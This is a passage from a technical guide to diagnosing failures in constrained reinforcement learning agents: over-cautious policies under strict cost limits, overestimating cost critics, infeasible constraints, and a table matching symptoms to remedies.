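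To diagnose this problem, a designer can check whether violations cluster in conditions that were rare in training or where the networks disagree.

### Agents too cautious to do the task

An agent can also satisfy its constraint by doing nothing useful. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), lowering CPO's cost limit reduced failures but made the policy increasingly cautious. With a limit of 0.01, the agent didn't move. The paper attributes this caution to heavy penalties early in training, which bias the agent's later learning. Resetting the agent is a known remedy for this bias, but failures during training rose significantly when the researchers tried it with another algorithm.

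Harsh penalties have a similar effect in *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that work from images. In its strictest setting, where a violation can end the episode and forfeit all reward, two safe versions of PPO earned almost nothing.

Overestimating cost can trap an agent in the same way. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a maze with a short, risky path and a long path whose cost is within the limit. A risk-averse agent took neither, apparently because it overestimated the cost of the long path and explored too cautiously to correct the estimate. An agent that explored more optimistically learned to take the long path.

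Critics that deliberately overestimate cost, such as the one Bharadhwaj and colleagues proposed, can obscure which actions are safer. If a critic assigns a cost of 30 to every steering angle, the policy gets no signal about which way to turn. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) therefore concentrates the overestimation where the critic is uncertain and predicted cost is high. On a navigation task, the error in its critic's gradients was 0.10, compared with 0.58 for an ordinary critic and 1.95 for a conservative one. On a task where a robot arm had to reach a target, return was 3.92, compared with −1.53 for the conservative critic, and cost was slightly lower. But average cost still exceeded the limit on four of the six tasks, so agents trained this way still need to be checked for violations.

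Before loosening a limit, the designer should check whether any policy can meet it. If none can, cost stays above the limit and the Lagrange multiplier keeps rising. If the agent is over-cautious, cost is well below the limit and the multiplier falls towards zero. The designer can also train a separate agent to minimise cost and ignore reward. If even that agent exceeds the limit, the constraint is probably infeasible.

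Standing still can also be the right answer. Suppose the only route to the goal takes 30 unsafe steps and the limit is 25 in every episode. The agent can stay within the limit only by not reaching the goal, and further training won't change that. But if a person or a hand-written controller can complete the task within the limit, an agent that stands still is over-cautious.

In small problems with known transition probabilities, a solver can check directly whether any policy meets the constraints. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes a solver that, if no policy does, finds the one that comes closest and shows how to relax the constraints.

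### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and multiplier rise and fall in cycles | Oscillating multiplier | Add a proportional term to the multiplier's update |
| Average cost within the limit, but a few disastrous episodes | Constraint on the average | Limit the worst episodes or every step |
| Cost near zero, with spikes late in training | Too few violations to learn from | Collect more violations in simulation |
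| Critic's estimates below the measured cost | Underestimation | Add cost near known unsafe states |
| Incidents with no recorded cost | Incomplete constraint | Add the missing harm to the cost function and retrain |
| Cost jumps when sensor readings change slightly | No margin for error | Train with a stricter limit |
| Violations mainly in rare or new conditions | Unfamiliar situations | Treat high uncertainty as unsafe |
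| Violations while the filter calculates a safe margin | Wrong model in the filter | Compare its predictions with recorded outcomes |
| No violations in tests, a few in use | Too few test episodes | Search for failures with an adversarial test |
| Cost far below the limit, return near zero | Over-caution | In simulation, start with a loose limit and tighten it gradually |
| Cost above the limit, multiplier still rising | Infeasible constraint | Train on cost alone to find the lowest achievable cost |
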